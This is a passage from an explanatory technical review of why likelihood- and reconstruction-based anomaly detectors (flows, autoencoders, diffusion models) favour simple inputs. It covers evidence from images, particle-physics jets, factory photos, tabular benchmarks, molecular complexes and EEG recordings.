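Probabilistic circuits, which are density models built from sums and products, provide many such statistics by construction. Each leaf holds the distribution of one variable. A product node multiplies distributions over separate groups of variables, and a sum node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same group. The top node gives the likelihood of the whole input, and every node below it gives the likelihood of some part.

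Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, record the likelihood of an input at every leaf and sum node. They average these lists over a batch of T inputs and measure the Euclidean distance to the list that the model predicts on average. The batch is anomalous if the squared distance exceeds

tr(Σ)/T + (z/T) √(2 tr(Σ²))

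where Σ is the covariance of the node likelihoods under the model, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. For suitably structured circuits, one can compute both the average list and Σ exactly, so the threshold requires no held-out data.

The tests used five collections of tabular data, with one class as normal data and each of the others in turn as anomalies. With batches of ten, the method detected 71.6% of anomalous batches, compared with 35.2% for a typicality test on the top node. With batches of 100, the figures were 98.7% and 60.8%. The method did not work on single inputs, where it detected only 4.0% of anomalies, less than the intended false-alarm rate. The nodes that differ most also show roughly where a batch is unusual. When the normal data was the digit 0 and the batch contained 8s, these nodes covered the middle of the image, where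 an 8 has an extra stroke.

The method's weakness is that it compares a batch with the model, and every model differs somewhat from the real data. Large batches make even small model errors detectable. With batches of 1,000, the false-alarm rate on real normal data rose to 17.8% for the tabular data and for MNIST shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. For full-size MNIST it was 82.3%.

The typicality test did much worse on the tabular data, with 75.3% false alarms at that batch size, but the comparison is not quite fair. Bhumika K and colleagues assume that no normal data is available after training, so they gave the test reference samples generated by the circuit. The original test uses real data for both H and the threshold, and its false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1%. The method from Bhumika K and colleagues also covers only discrete data so far.

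### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon keep the likelihood as the score but change the input. They start from the experiment described earlier, in which they added Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images. This requires knowing in advance which images are anomalies. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, the AUROC rose steadily with the noise's standard deviation σ and was close to 1 once σ passed about 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels.

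They explain this with a bound based on the entropy decomposition. If Q is the distribution of the anomalies and d the number of dimensions, the normal data's average log-likelihood exceeds that of the noisy anomalies by at least

(d/2) ln(e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ p)

The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of the anomalies after the noise is added. The other two terms make up the average code length of normal data.

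The bound can be checked against the experiment using the Glow code lengths given earlier. With 2.057 bits per dimension as the entropy of SVHN and 3.464 as the code length of CIFAR-10, the bound becomes positive at σ = 0.0097. If the true entropy of SVHN were much lower, this value would rise only to about 0.0104. Both values agree well with the experiment, although the code lengths come from a different Glow model.

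Entropy does not explain every result. Kim and Yoon also tested pure noise of varying strength as the anomaly. The AUROC rose at similar noise levels for Glow models trained on CelebA and SVHN, and these levels were lower than for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon consider the entropy of CelebA comparable to that of CIFAR-10, and they attribute the difference between the two to the divergence, which their bound leaves out.

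In practice, there are no labels showing which images should get noise, so Kim and Yoon use a second network to set the amount for each image. They run the training images through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, clip unusually large feature values, and store the features. For a new image, λ is the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored ones. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the image and score the result with the flow. The standard deviation is 0.02 for a similarity of 0.95 and rises to 0.10 for a similarity of 0.75.

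Their noise-only variant uses 0.1 instead of 0.4. The table gives AUROCs with ResFlow for the five pairs they regard as known failures. The last column shows the results of ranking images by λ, without a flow.

| Trained on | Anomalies | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
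| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

On the other five pairs, which include SVHN and MNIST as normal data, all three of the new scores were above 0.998.

### What the flow contributes

The AUROCs are far better than the typicality test's, but similarity alone equals or beats the full method on nine of the ten pairs, as Kim and Yoon acknowledge. They take the success of the noise-only variant as a sign that a flow's likelihood depends more on entropy than on content.

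A simpler explanation for that variant is that the flow only converts λ into another number. In 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation of random noise can be estimated to within about 1.3% from the length of the noise vector. If stronger noise always gets a lower likelihood, ranking by likelihood is almost the same as ranking by λ. An untrained standard Gaussian would work as well, since its density also falls as the noise gets stronger. The last two columns of the table are nearly identical, which fits this explanation. ResNet-152 would then supply all the information about content.

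To show that the flow can add something, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separate normal data from anomalies only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the full method then reached 0.816. This beats the random numbers alone, but the plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0.997 on this pair, so the badly chosen random numbers removed much of the information the flow provided.

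One test used real similarities and MNIST digits damaged in fifteen ways. The full method's AUROC was at most 0.009 higher than that of similarity alone, for changes in brightness, and up to 0.020 lower, for changes in size. Both did poorly on rotated digits, with AUROCs of about 0.62.

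## Reconstruction error and diffusion models

Many anomaly detectors score inputs by reconstruction error rather than likelihood. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an input into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that code. Training minimises the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the values of the input and the rebuilt copy. The detector is an autoencoder trained on normal data, and it flags inputs with a large error. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018) gives the usual reasoning, which is that an autoencoder trained on one kind of data should rebuild a sufficiently different kind poorly.

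Reconstruction error depends partly on how hard an input is to rebuild. Simple inputs are easy to rebuild, so an autoencoder trained on complex data can rebuild simpler anomalies with less error than the normal data.

### Anomalies inside the learned subspace

A linear autoencoder for images of 2 by 2 pixels shows the problem. Pixel values are measured from mid-grey, and any such image is a sum of four patterns: uniform brightness, a left–right contrast, a top–bottom contrast and a checkerboard. Each pattern has values of ±½, so the squared amounts of the four patterns add up to the sum of the squared pixel values. Suppose that in normal images these amounts vary independently around zero, with standard deviations of 20, 10, 10 and 2.

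The best linear autoencoder with a three-number code keeps the first three amounts and drops the checkerboard. Its average squared error on normal images is 2²/4 = 1 per pixel. A blank image contains only the brightness pattern, so the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly, whatever its shade. Every blank image scores as less anomalous than practically every normal one, so the AUROC is 0.

When the datasets are swapped, the autoencoder trains on blank images and needs a code of only one number, the brightness. It loses both contrasts and the checkerboard of the complex images, so its average error on them is (10² + 10² + 2²)/4 = 51 per pixel. Its error on blank images is zero, so the AUROC is 1. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same asymmetry with likelihoods.

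*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves a more general result. The best linear autoencoder with a d-number code projects each input onto the flat subspace spanned by the d directions in which the data vary most. A point already in that subspace is its own projection, so its reconstruction error is zero. The subspace extends without limit, so it contains points arbitrarily far from all the training data. These points need not be simple. For example, a factory sensor could produce one by reporting a familiar combination of readings scaled up a thousandfold.

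Nonlinear networks can fail in the same way. Many use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes give an example in which the normal data lie on a diagonal line and every unit is active for every data point. The network is then linear both on the data and further along the diagonal, where it reconstructs distant anomalies perfectly. Bouman and Heskes also found similar behaviour in experiments on synthetic tabular data and real images.

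Other researchers have blamed codes that are too wide, which let a network copy its input. Bouman and Heskes accept that a narrow code can prevent copying, but found that distant anomalies could still have low errors. They also doubt two common additions, measuring how far an input's code is from normal codes and how densely normal codes surround it, because an anomaly's code can lie close to those of normal data.

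### Top quarks and ordinary jets

Particle physicists use autoencoders to look for effects that no theory has predicted. According to *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (2026), the ATLAS collaboration has published two searches of Large Hadron Collider (LHC) data that use an autoencoder to pick out anomalous collisions. Collisions at the LHC produce narrow sprays of particles called jets.

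Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, tested such a detector on images of two kinds of simulated jets, treating each kind in turn as the normal data. Each image was 40 by 40 pixels. QCD jets, named after the theory of the strong nuclear force, start from a light quark or a gluon and deposit most of their energy in a few central pixels. Top jets come from the decay of a top quark and tend to have three cores. Finke and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder, which compressed each image to 32 numbers, on 100,000 jets of one kind.

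The autoencoder trained on QCD jets detected top jets well (AUROC about 0.92), as earlier studies had found. The one trained on top jets did worse than chance at detecting QCD jets (AUROC about 0.37). Both AUROCs are calculated from two figures that Finke and colleagues report. One is the difference between the AUROCs, 0.55, and the other is the area between the two curves, 0.28, which equals the sum of the AUROCs minus one.

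A few bright pixels dominate the squared error. After about 100 passes through the training data, the network reconstructed the four brightest pixels of an example jet very well but still failed to reconstruct most of the dimmer ones. QCD jets have fewer non-zero pixels on average, so there are fewer for the network to miss. Even when a QCD jet and a top jet had the same number of non-zero pixels, the network trained on top jets reconstructed the QCD jet better.

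Compared with training on QCD jets, training on top jets lowered the error on top jets and raised it on QCD jets, but not by enough to make up for the difference in complexity. The entropy decomposition describes similar opposing effects on likelihoods.

A more powerful autoencoder wouldn't necessarily detect anomalies better. Finke and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that reconstructed every input perfectly would be useless, because anomalies would have zero error too.

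They tried two fixes. One brightens the dim pixels before training, for example by replacing each value with its square root. The other changes the loss by blurring both the input and the rebuilt image before comparing them, so that energy placed one pixel away from its true position adds little to the loss. The AUROCs below are calculated from their two published measures and are accurate to about 0.01.

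| Pixel values | Loss | Trained on QCD jets, tested on top jets | Trained on top jets, tested on QCD jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Square root | Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Fourth root | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Logarithmic | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Every non-zero pixel set to one | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Unchanged | Blurred | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Square root | Blurred | 0.90 | 0.63 |
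| Logarithmic | Blurred | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Several settings detect both kinds of anomaly better than chance, but most of the improvement on QCD jets has little to do with learning what top jets look like. Brightening the dim pixels reverses the bias, so that jets with few non-zero pixels have larger errors. Finke and colleagues compared these detectors with one that uses no network and flags jets with few non-zero pixels. None of the autoencoders trained on top jets with the ordinary loss beat it, and those trained with the blurred loss and brightened pixels only came close. Similarly, ranking images by PNG file size gave almost the same order as the trained networks did.

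Finke and colleagues recommend at least swapping the normal data and the anomalies when testing a detector. The original autoencoder would have looked very good in a test on top jets alone. Finke and colleagues accept that a biased detector is still useful to a physicist who is looking only for anomalies more complex than the background, but note that it would miss the simpler jets that some theories of dark matter predict.

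### Penalising good reconstruction elsewhere

Ordinary training lowers the reconstruction error on normal data but does nothing to raise it elsewhere. *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* describes the normalised autoencoder as one alternative that such failures motivated. Bouman and Heskes credit it to Yoon and colleagues (2021), who had shown that an autoencoder's learned surface can run through the gap between two clusters of normal data, so the network also reconstructs points there.

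A normalised autoencoder turns the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the density integrate to one. Models of this form are called energy-based models. Maximum likelihood training then minimises the average of E(x) + log Z over the normal data. When the network's weights change slightly, the change in this objective is

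(average change in E over the normal data) − (average change in E over samples from the model)

Each training step therefore lowers the reconstruction error on normal data and raises it on the model's own samples. Those samples fall where the error is low, so if the network reconstructs a region outside the data well, samples appear there and training raises the error. The two effects cancel on average once the samples follow the same distribution as the data.

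For example, suppose the normal data lie on the diagonal between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), inputs can range from −100 to 100 in each direction, and the autoencoder initially reconstructs the whole diagonal perfectly. The density is then uniform along the diagonal, and about 99% of the model's samples fall outside the data's segment. A normalised autoencoder therefore still needs almost all of its training, even though an ordinary one would have nothing left to learn.

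After training, a normalised autoencoder's reconstruction error equals −log p(x) minus a constant, log Z. Ranking inputs by error is therefore the same as ranking them by likelihood, and can have the same problems. In the earlier Gaussian example, a perfectly trained normalised autoencoder would give anomalies from the narrow Gaussian smaller errors than normal data from the wide one. The training removes low errors in regions where normal data never occur, but it cannot correct for high density inside the region where they do.

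### Screw holes and scratches

Complexity can also vary within the normal data. *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* (Matsubara, Hama and colleagues, 2018) studies photographs of machine parts, which have both flat surfaces and threaded screw holes. Sound screw holes look different depending on the lighting, the camera angle and where the groove starts, so a generative model gives them a lower likelihood than a flat surface, even one with a small scratch.

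They used a VAE whose decoder outputs two numbers for each pixel, a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ. The usual anomaly score, the negative of the lower bound on log p(x), is then a sum of three terms:

score = D + A + M

D is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution over codes to the prior. The other two terms add up contributions from the pixels:

A = Σ ½ log(2πσ²)  and  M = Σ (x − μ)² / 2σ²

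A is large where the decoder predicts a wide spread, and M is large where the error is large compared with that spread. The illustrative figures below show how one term can be large at a pixel where the other is small. Errors and σ are in grey levels.

| Pixel | σ | Error | A | M | A + M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound flat surface | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| Scratched flat surface | 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 2.00 | 2.92 |
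| Sound screw groove | 10 | 10 | 3.22 | 0.50 | 3.72 |

The full score ranks the sound groove as more anomalous than the scratch, while M alone gives the right order. A plain autoencoder does worse than the full score because it has no σ and compares squared errors of 100 and 4 directly.

Matsubara and colleagues therefore train the VAE as usual but score new images with M alone, which they call the unregularised score. Dropping A is closely related to the entropy correction in likelihood ratios. The entropy of the decoder's Gaussian measures how unpredictable the image should be under the decoder. It equals A plus ½ for each pixel, so subtracting it leaves M, up to a constant.

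They tested the score on house numbers from SVHN, where the anomalies were images with a 4 by 4 square erased, and on two sets of photographs from a car-parts manufacturer's production lines. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Data | Plain autoencoder | VAE, full score | VAE, M alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers with erased squares | – | 0.745 | 0.943 |
| Screw holes | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.869 |
| Gear teeth | 0.824 | 0.926 | 0.930 |

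The gain is large for the screw holes and tiny for the gears, whose surfaces are more uniform, which fits the explanation. The results for house numbers also fit, since A was lower for simple digits such as 1 and 7 than for 6 and 8, while M hardly depended on the digit. For the factory data, Matsubara and colleagues report each score's AUROC under the network settings that made it highest, so those figures are somewhat optimistic.

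The factory detector scored overlapping patches of 96 by 96 pixels and flagged a part if any patch's score exceeded the threshold. A single intricate patch can therefore cause a false alarm, which makes correcting for complexity especially valuable.

M could still miss an anomaly that is too simple. If the decoder predicts a spread σ of 10 grey levels for a groove that has worn smooth, and the error is only 1, M for that pixel is 0.005, far below the 0.5 of a sound pixel. The encoder might detect the smooth surface and lead the decoder to predict a smaller σ, but a small M would never trigger an alarm by itself. The tests covered small defects such as cracks and chipped teeth, so they don't show how well M would work on blank images or on a simpler dataset.

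### Likelihood and reconstruction in diffusion models

A diffusion model can provide both a likelihood and a reconstruction error. For the likelihood that comes from the differential equation, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, give the formula

log p(x₀) = log p₁(x₁) + ∫₀¹ tr(∂f/∂x) dt

Here x₀ is the clean input, x₁ is the point where its path ends, p₁ is the Gaussian density of the noise, and f is the velocity along the path. At each step, the network predicts the clean input, and f points away from that prediction. The trace, tr, measures how fast a small volume around the point is expanding. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, so Graber and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the matrix of derivatives by random vectors.

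Suppose one-dimensional data follow a standard Gaussian and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The noisy data then have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16, and the path carries the point 1 to 3.16. The density of the noisy data there is 0.0765. Multiplying it by the expansion factor, also 3.16, gives 0.242, the density of a standard Gaussian at 1.

As the results of Kamkari and colleagues on SVHN showed, this likelihood fails on simple images about as badly as a flow's does.

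To get a reconstruction error, one adds noise to the input up to a chosen level, runs the denoising steps back to a clean image, and measures how far the result is from the original. Errors from several noise levels can be combined into one score. The noise level controls how much of the input the model can use, as the code's width does in an autoencoder. The model can rebuild almost anything when there is little noise, because most of the input survives, but as the noise increases it has to fill in more of the image from what it learned about the training data.

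The 2 by 2 images show that replacing the narrow code with noise need not solve the problem. Suppose each pixel receives noise with a standard deviation of 10, and an ideal denoiser estimates the clean image in one step. The denoiser multiplies the amount of each pattern by s²/(s² + 10²), where s is that pattern's standard deviation in the normal data. This factor is 0.8 for brightness, 0.5 for each contrast and 0.04 for the checkerboard. The average squared error per pixel is 46.0 for normal images but 32.5 for blank images with the same range of brightness, because the denoiser removes real contrast from normal images and blank images have no contrast to remove.

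Graber and colleagues mention the same weakness in practice: powerful decoders often rebuild simple anomalies successfully even when their content is new.

### Rectified flows

Several recent image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, are rectified flows, which connect noise and data by straight lines. Each training example is a mixture x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε of an image x and noise ε, and the network learns to predict the direction x − ε.

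Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, found that these models are also biased towards simple images. They were trying to identify which images a model had been trained on, not to detect anomalies. For each image, they averaged the network's predictions over five draws of noise. The noise has a mean of zero, so if the model has memorised the image, the average should be close to it. Their score is the squared distance between the average and the image, a kind of one-step reconstruction error.

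On held-out images, the correlation between this error and compressed file size was 0.83 for CIFAR-10, 0.88 for SVHN and 0.78 for TinyImageNet. On training images, it was lower, at 0.60, 0.85 and 0.53, perhaps because the model had memorised some complex images and so had small errors on them too.

Dividing the error by the image's JPEG size made training images easier to distinguish from held-out ones, raising the AUROC from 0.751 to 0.849 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.764 to 0.930 for TinyImageNet. The error therefore contained information about which images the model had seen, but differences in complexity had hidden much of it. Serrà and colleagues also correct for complexity when they use likelihoods, but they subtract the compressed size instead of dividing by it.

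There is less evidence on the likelihoods of rectified flows. Rao and Moyer show the CIFAR-10 images with the highest and lowest likelihoods, and the simpler images have the higher likelihoods. They regard this as the same bias that *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* reported for diffusion models in 2023. They only compare images from the same dataset, so they do not measure how often a rectified flow would assign higher likelihoods to a simpler dataset than to its own training data.

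### The path from data to noise

A diffusion detector can also measure the path itself. Tortuosity is the path's length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A path that goes 3 units in one direction and then 4 at a right angle is 7 units long but ends 5 units from where it started, so its tortuosity is 1.4. Other statistics measure how fast the point moves, how sharply its velocity changes, and how much the velocity differs between neighbouring points.

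According to Graber and colleagues, Heng and colleagues (2024) measured the rate of change and curvature of these paths on standard image benchmarks and found that these measures resisted the complexity bias. The idea is that the network learns to move normal inputs efficiently during training, so anomalies should take longer, more erratic paths.

This reasoning is less convincing for very simple anomalies. In the example of 2 by 2 images, the equation multiplies the amount of each pattern by its own growing factor. A blank image contains only one pattern, so it moves in a straight line, with a tortuosity of 1. A normal image contains several patterns that grow at different rates, so its path curves. A detector that flagged only winding paths would therefore rank every blank image as more normal than the normal data. Path statistics can still separate blank images from normal ones if the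 detector also flags unusually direct paths.

Graber and colleagues applied path statistics to complexes in which a small molecule, or ligand, is bound to a protein. Drug designers use models to predict how tightly the two bind, but these predictions become unreliable for unfamiliar proteins. Graber and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the positions and types of the atoms and protein building blocks in 10,510 complexes, leaving out seven whole families of proteins to serve as anomalies.

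On eight of the nine test sets, the likelihood broadly followed how similar the complexes were to the training data. Across those eight sets, a lower median likelihood also went with larger errors in a separate model that predicts binding strength, with a correlation of −0.88.

The exception was the carbonic anhydrases, whose complexes scored as more typical than the training data. These complexes are much simpler than the rest and have fewer ligand atoms, and Graber and colleagues attribute their scores to the same complexity bias as in images.

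Molecular complexes with fewer atoms have fewer coordinates, whereas images of equal size all have the same number of pixels. The log-density is a sum over all coordinates. Measuring positions in nanometres instead of ångströms would add 2.3 nats per coordinate, so a complex with 30 more coordinates than another would gain 69 nats more. How small and large complexes rank by log-density therefore depends partly on the unit of length.

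To correct the bias, Graber and colleagues combined the likelihood with 18 statistics of the path. They fitted one density to these 19 values for normal complexes and another for anomalous ones, and used the ratio of the two densities as the score. For comparison, they fitted five standard anomaly detectors to features from GEMS, the binding-strength model. The table gives the AUROC of the path-based detector and of the best of these five for each family.

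| Anomalous family | Likelihood and path statistics | Features from GEMS |
|---|---|---|
| HIV proteases | 0.963 | 0.922 |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.951 | 0.728 |
| HSP82 chaperones | 0.939 | 0.659 |
| Urokinase-type activators | 0.888 | 0.928 |
| Serine/threonine kinases | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| Oestrogen receptors | 0.754 | 0.721 |
| Transporter proteins | 0.639 | 0.919 |

Path statistics raised the AUROC for the carbonic anhydrases, which had looked more normal than the training data, to 0.951. Graber and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised. The diffusion model learned without labels or anomalies, but the detector built on it used labelled anomalies. They divided each anomalous family into training, validation and test parts, and fitted the anomalous density to the training part. The five detectors on GEMS features learned from normal complexes alone, so the comparison gives the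 path statistics an advantage.

Access to examples matters most for the carbonic anhydrases. A detector trained on some of them can learn that an unusually high likelihood is a sign of an anomaly, even without any path statistics. The likelihood also ranked as the most informative of the 19 values across the test sets, although several path statistics came close. Each family had its own detector, so the AUROCs do not measure how well the method would detect a family it had no examples of.

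## Which data and which benchmarks show the failure

Most of the reversals so far come from a few pairs of image datasets. Banks and factories more often keep their data, such as payments or machine measurements, in tables. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon tested likelihood on 47 such tables and found almost no reversals.

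### Forty-seven tables

The tables come from ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection, and Kim, Phee and Yoon used all of them to avoid picking favourable cases. For each table, they trained NICE, an early constant-volume flow, on half of the normal rows, then scored the other half and all the anomalies.

The flow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.8575, higher than that of any of the 13 other detectors. The next best, a neural network method called DRL, reached 0.8363. The plain likelihood also beat the typicality test on every overall measure, and NICE beat the more flexible RealNVP. These averages are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose each detector's settings by its average AUROC on the same 47 tables.

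The AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one tabular dataset, yeast, where it was 0.465. It was between 0.5 and 0.6 on four others. None of the tabular datasets had an AUROC as low as the 0.06 to 0.16 that image models get on SVHN.

### When a reversed ranking counts as a failure

Kim, Phee and Yoon do not count even yeast as a failure. They argue that a low AUROC may only mean that a dataset is hard, so they compare the likelihood with rival detectors. Under their definition, a failure has to meet two conditions:

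1. The share of rivals with a higher AUROC than the likelihood exceeds a threshold β.
2. Among those better rivals, even the smallest lead exceeds a threshold γ.

They tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and of γ from 0.3 to 0.6. Seven of the 13 rivals did better on yeast, the closest by only 0.0002, so yeast meets neither condition. Eight rivals had AUROCs below 0.5 on yeast, and the best reached only 0.632.

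Oddly, the second condition can make a likelihood count as a failure because one of its rivals got worse. Suppose a likelihood has an AUROC of 0.06, twelve rivals have 0.95, and a thirteenth has 0.07. The smallest lead among the better rivals is 0.01, so the likelihood does not fail. If the thirteenth rival drops to 0.05, it is no longer a better rival. The smallest lead is then 0.89, and the same likelihood fails for every β below 12/13.

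Whether a result counts as a failure also depends on which models are used for comparison, as Kim, Phee and Yoon acknowledge. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 ranks SVHN images as more normal than CIFAR-10 images, but this would not count as a failure if the comparison models were PixelCNN++ and a diffusion model, because their likelihoods fail almost as badly. Difficulty alone should give an AUROC close to 0.5, not below it. When most detectors score below 0.5 on a dataset, one possible reason is that its anomalies lie nearer the middle of the normal data than normal points do, which would cause errors in detectors based on distance as well as density.

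The main result doesn't depend on this definition, though. No rival beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table, so with γ at 0.3 or above, no table could have counted as a failure, even if the condition used the largest lead. The count of one mild reversal in 47 tables is better evidence.

### Low dimension and weak correlation

Kim, Phee and Yoon give two reasons why results on tables differ from results on images. The first is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most ADBench tables have under 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. When anomalies have lower entropy, their advantage in likelihood can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, as in the earlier example with two Gaussians.

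To test this, they used independent component analysis to reduce each image to a smaller number of values. Each value is the amount of one pattern in the image, and these amounts vary almost independently. They then trained RealNVPs with fully connected layers on these values. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on | Anomalies | 1,024 values | 256 values | 30 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
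| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

Fewer dimensions weaken the reversal but do not remove it. An image with 30 values is no larger than a row in many of the tables, yet SVHN still tends to score higher than the normal data. The bound in the Gaussian example also guarantees a reversal in at least 87% of pairs in 30 dimensions. Low dimension therefore cannot be the only reason that tables do not show the reversal.

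InternetAds has 1,555 columns, the most of any table. The flow's AUROC on it was 0.875 with all columns, fell to 0.818 when the columns were reduced to 500 values, and rose to 0.858 when a tenth of those values were dropped. Kim, Phee and Yoon call this result consistent with their explanation but not conclusive. The support is weak because the flow did best with every column included.

Their second reason is that columns in a table correlate less than neighbouring pixels do. They measure this indirectly, by dividing the data's intrinsic dimension by the number of values in each example. The ratio is low when values are strongly correlated, because they can then vary in only a few directions. It is 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, but 0.417 for a table of satellite measurements and 0.810 for one of waveforms.

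The difference is large, but its link to detection is less clear. Among the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. The study doesn't report this percentage for the other 19 tables, so we cannot tell whether low ratios are more common where the flow does worse. SVHN has the lowest ratio of the four image sets listed in the study, yet flows trained on it detect CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. In the experiment above, the ranking stayed reversed even after independent component analysis removed the linear correlation between the values.

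A more straightforward explanation may be that anomalies in tables are seldom simpler than the normal data. A fraudulent payment or a failing machine may well produce unusually scattered values, and likelihood should detect such anomalies in any number of dimensions. Kim, Phee and Yoon note that nobody knows how the entropies of normal and anomalous data compare in real tables, so their benchmark cannot show whether this explanation or theirs is correct. They also left out raw genetic data, which would be a harder test because it has tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns.

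### Features in place of pixels

ADBench also includes ten image and text datasets in which a pretrained network has turned each item into a list of features. Kim, Phee and Yoon ran the same flow on these, and it beat six other neural detectors on nine of the ten. Its AUROC was 0.9527 for CIFAR-10, 0.9455 for FashionMNIST and 0.5842 for SVHN.

These figures don't contradict the earlier ones. The benchmark follows the common practice of treating one class of a dataset as normal and the others as anomalies, so the SVHN figure measures how well the flow tells one digit from the others, not house numbers from animals. All seven neural detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.584 on SVHN, which suggests that the features contain little information about digits.

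The results show that a flow's density can be a good score when the features already describe content. They provide little evidence about density on raw pixels, because the flow never receives pixels and the pretrained network may account for most of the performance. The RealNVPs that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on features support the same conclusion.

### Brain recordings

The reversal also appears in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and it is easier to interpret there than in images. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a generative model similar to a rectified flow on recordings from a hospital collection of more than 2,300 people. Each input was two seconds long, with 19 channels measured 100 times per second, for a total of 3,800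 values, slightly more than in a CIFAR-10 image.

The researchers made each anomaly by altering a normal held-out recording in a way that could happen by accident in a clinic, such as through a wrong filter setting or swapped electrodes. They could control the size of each change, and the table gives AUROCs for the mildest and strongest versions. The last column is for Signal in the Noise, a test they helped to develop, which maps a recording back to the model's noise and checks whether the result looks like Gaussian noise.

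| Change | Likelihood, mildest | Likelihood, strongest | Typicality, strongest | Signal in the Noise, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast waves removed | 0.461 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Sampling rate too high | 0.369 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Slow waves removed | 0.475 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.872 |
| Channels shuffled | 0.607 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 |

Removing fast waves smooths the signal, and so does sampling at too high a rate, because this stretches the recording the model receives. The more the signal was smoothed, the higher its likelihood. The model assigned almost every altered recording a higher likelihood than almost every normal one when everything above 15 cycles per second was filtered out. Among the unaltered recordings, flat segments had the highest likelihoods and segments with violent artefacts had the lowest. A second dataset, with 1,122 patients, showed the same pattern.

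Reordering the channels in the same way throughout the data leaves the entropy unchanged, so it can change the average likelihood only through the divergence term of the entropy decomposition. The shuffled data score lower on average, as anomalies should, so the likelihood does respond to misplaced electrodes. Smoothing the signal, by contrast, lowers its entropy, which raises the average likelihood by more than the divergence lowers it.

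More training data made likelihood worse at detecting recordings with the wrong sampling rate, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that a better fit need not improve detection. Missing these anomalies would matter in a clinic, because a classifier that labels recordings as healthy or abnormal was much less accurate on them. It was right on 80.5% of unaltered recordings and 67.5% of an equal mix of unaltered and altered ones. This implies an accuracy of about 54.5% on the altered recordings, where guessing would give about 50%.

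### Text and sound

The text equivalent of a blank image is a passage that repeats itself. Once a language model detects the repetition, it should need very few bits to encode further copies. Suppose ordinary prose takes 6 bits per word and each word of a repeated copy takes 0.5 bits. Ten copies of a 20-word sentence would then take 120 + 9 × 10 = 210 bits, while 200 words of ordinary prose would take 1,200.

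That is a prediction with invented figures. The text experiments by Kim, Phee and Yoon do not test it, because they gave their flow features of whole passages instead of words and used other kinds of news or reviews as anomalies. AUROCs on these datasets ranged from 0.501 for film reviews to 0.759 for news articles. The bacterial DNA that Ren and colleagues studied is closer to raw text, but the likelihood detected new bacteria poorly and did not reverse the ranking.

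The EEG results are the closest evidence for sound. Like an EEG, a sound recording is a series of measurements of a wave, and a muffled recording has lost its high frequencies. By the same reasoning, a model of speech should give high likelihoods to muffled speech and higher ones to silence. Speech has a different structure from brain activity, though, so the EEG results make this plausible but don't establish it.

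### What the standard image pairs measure

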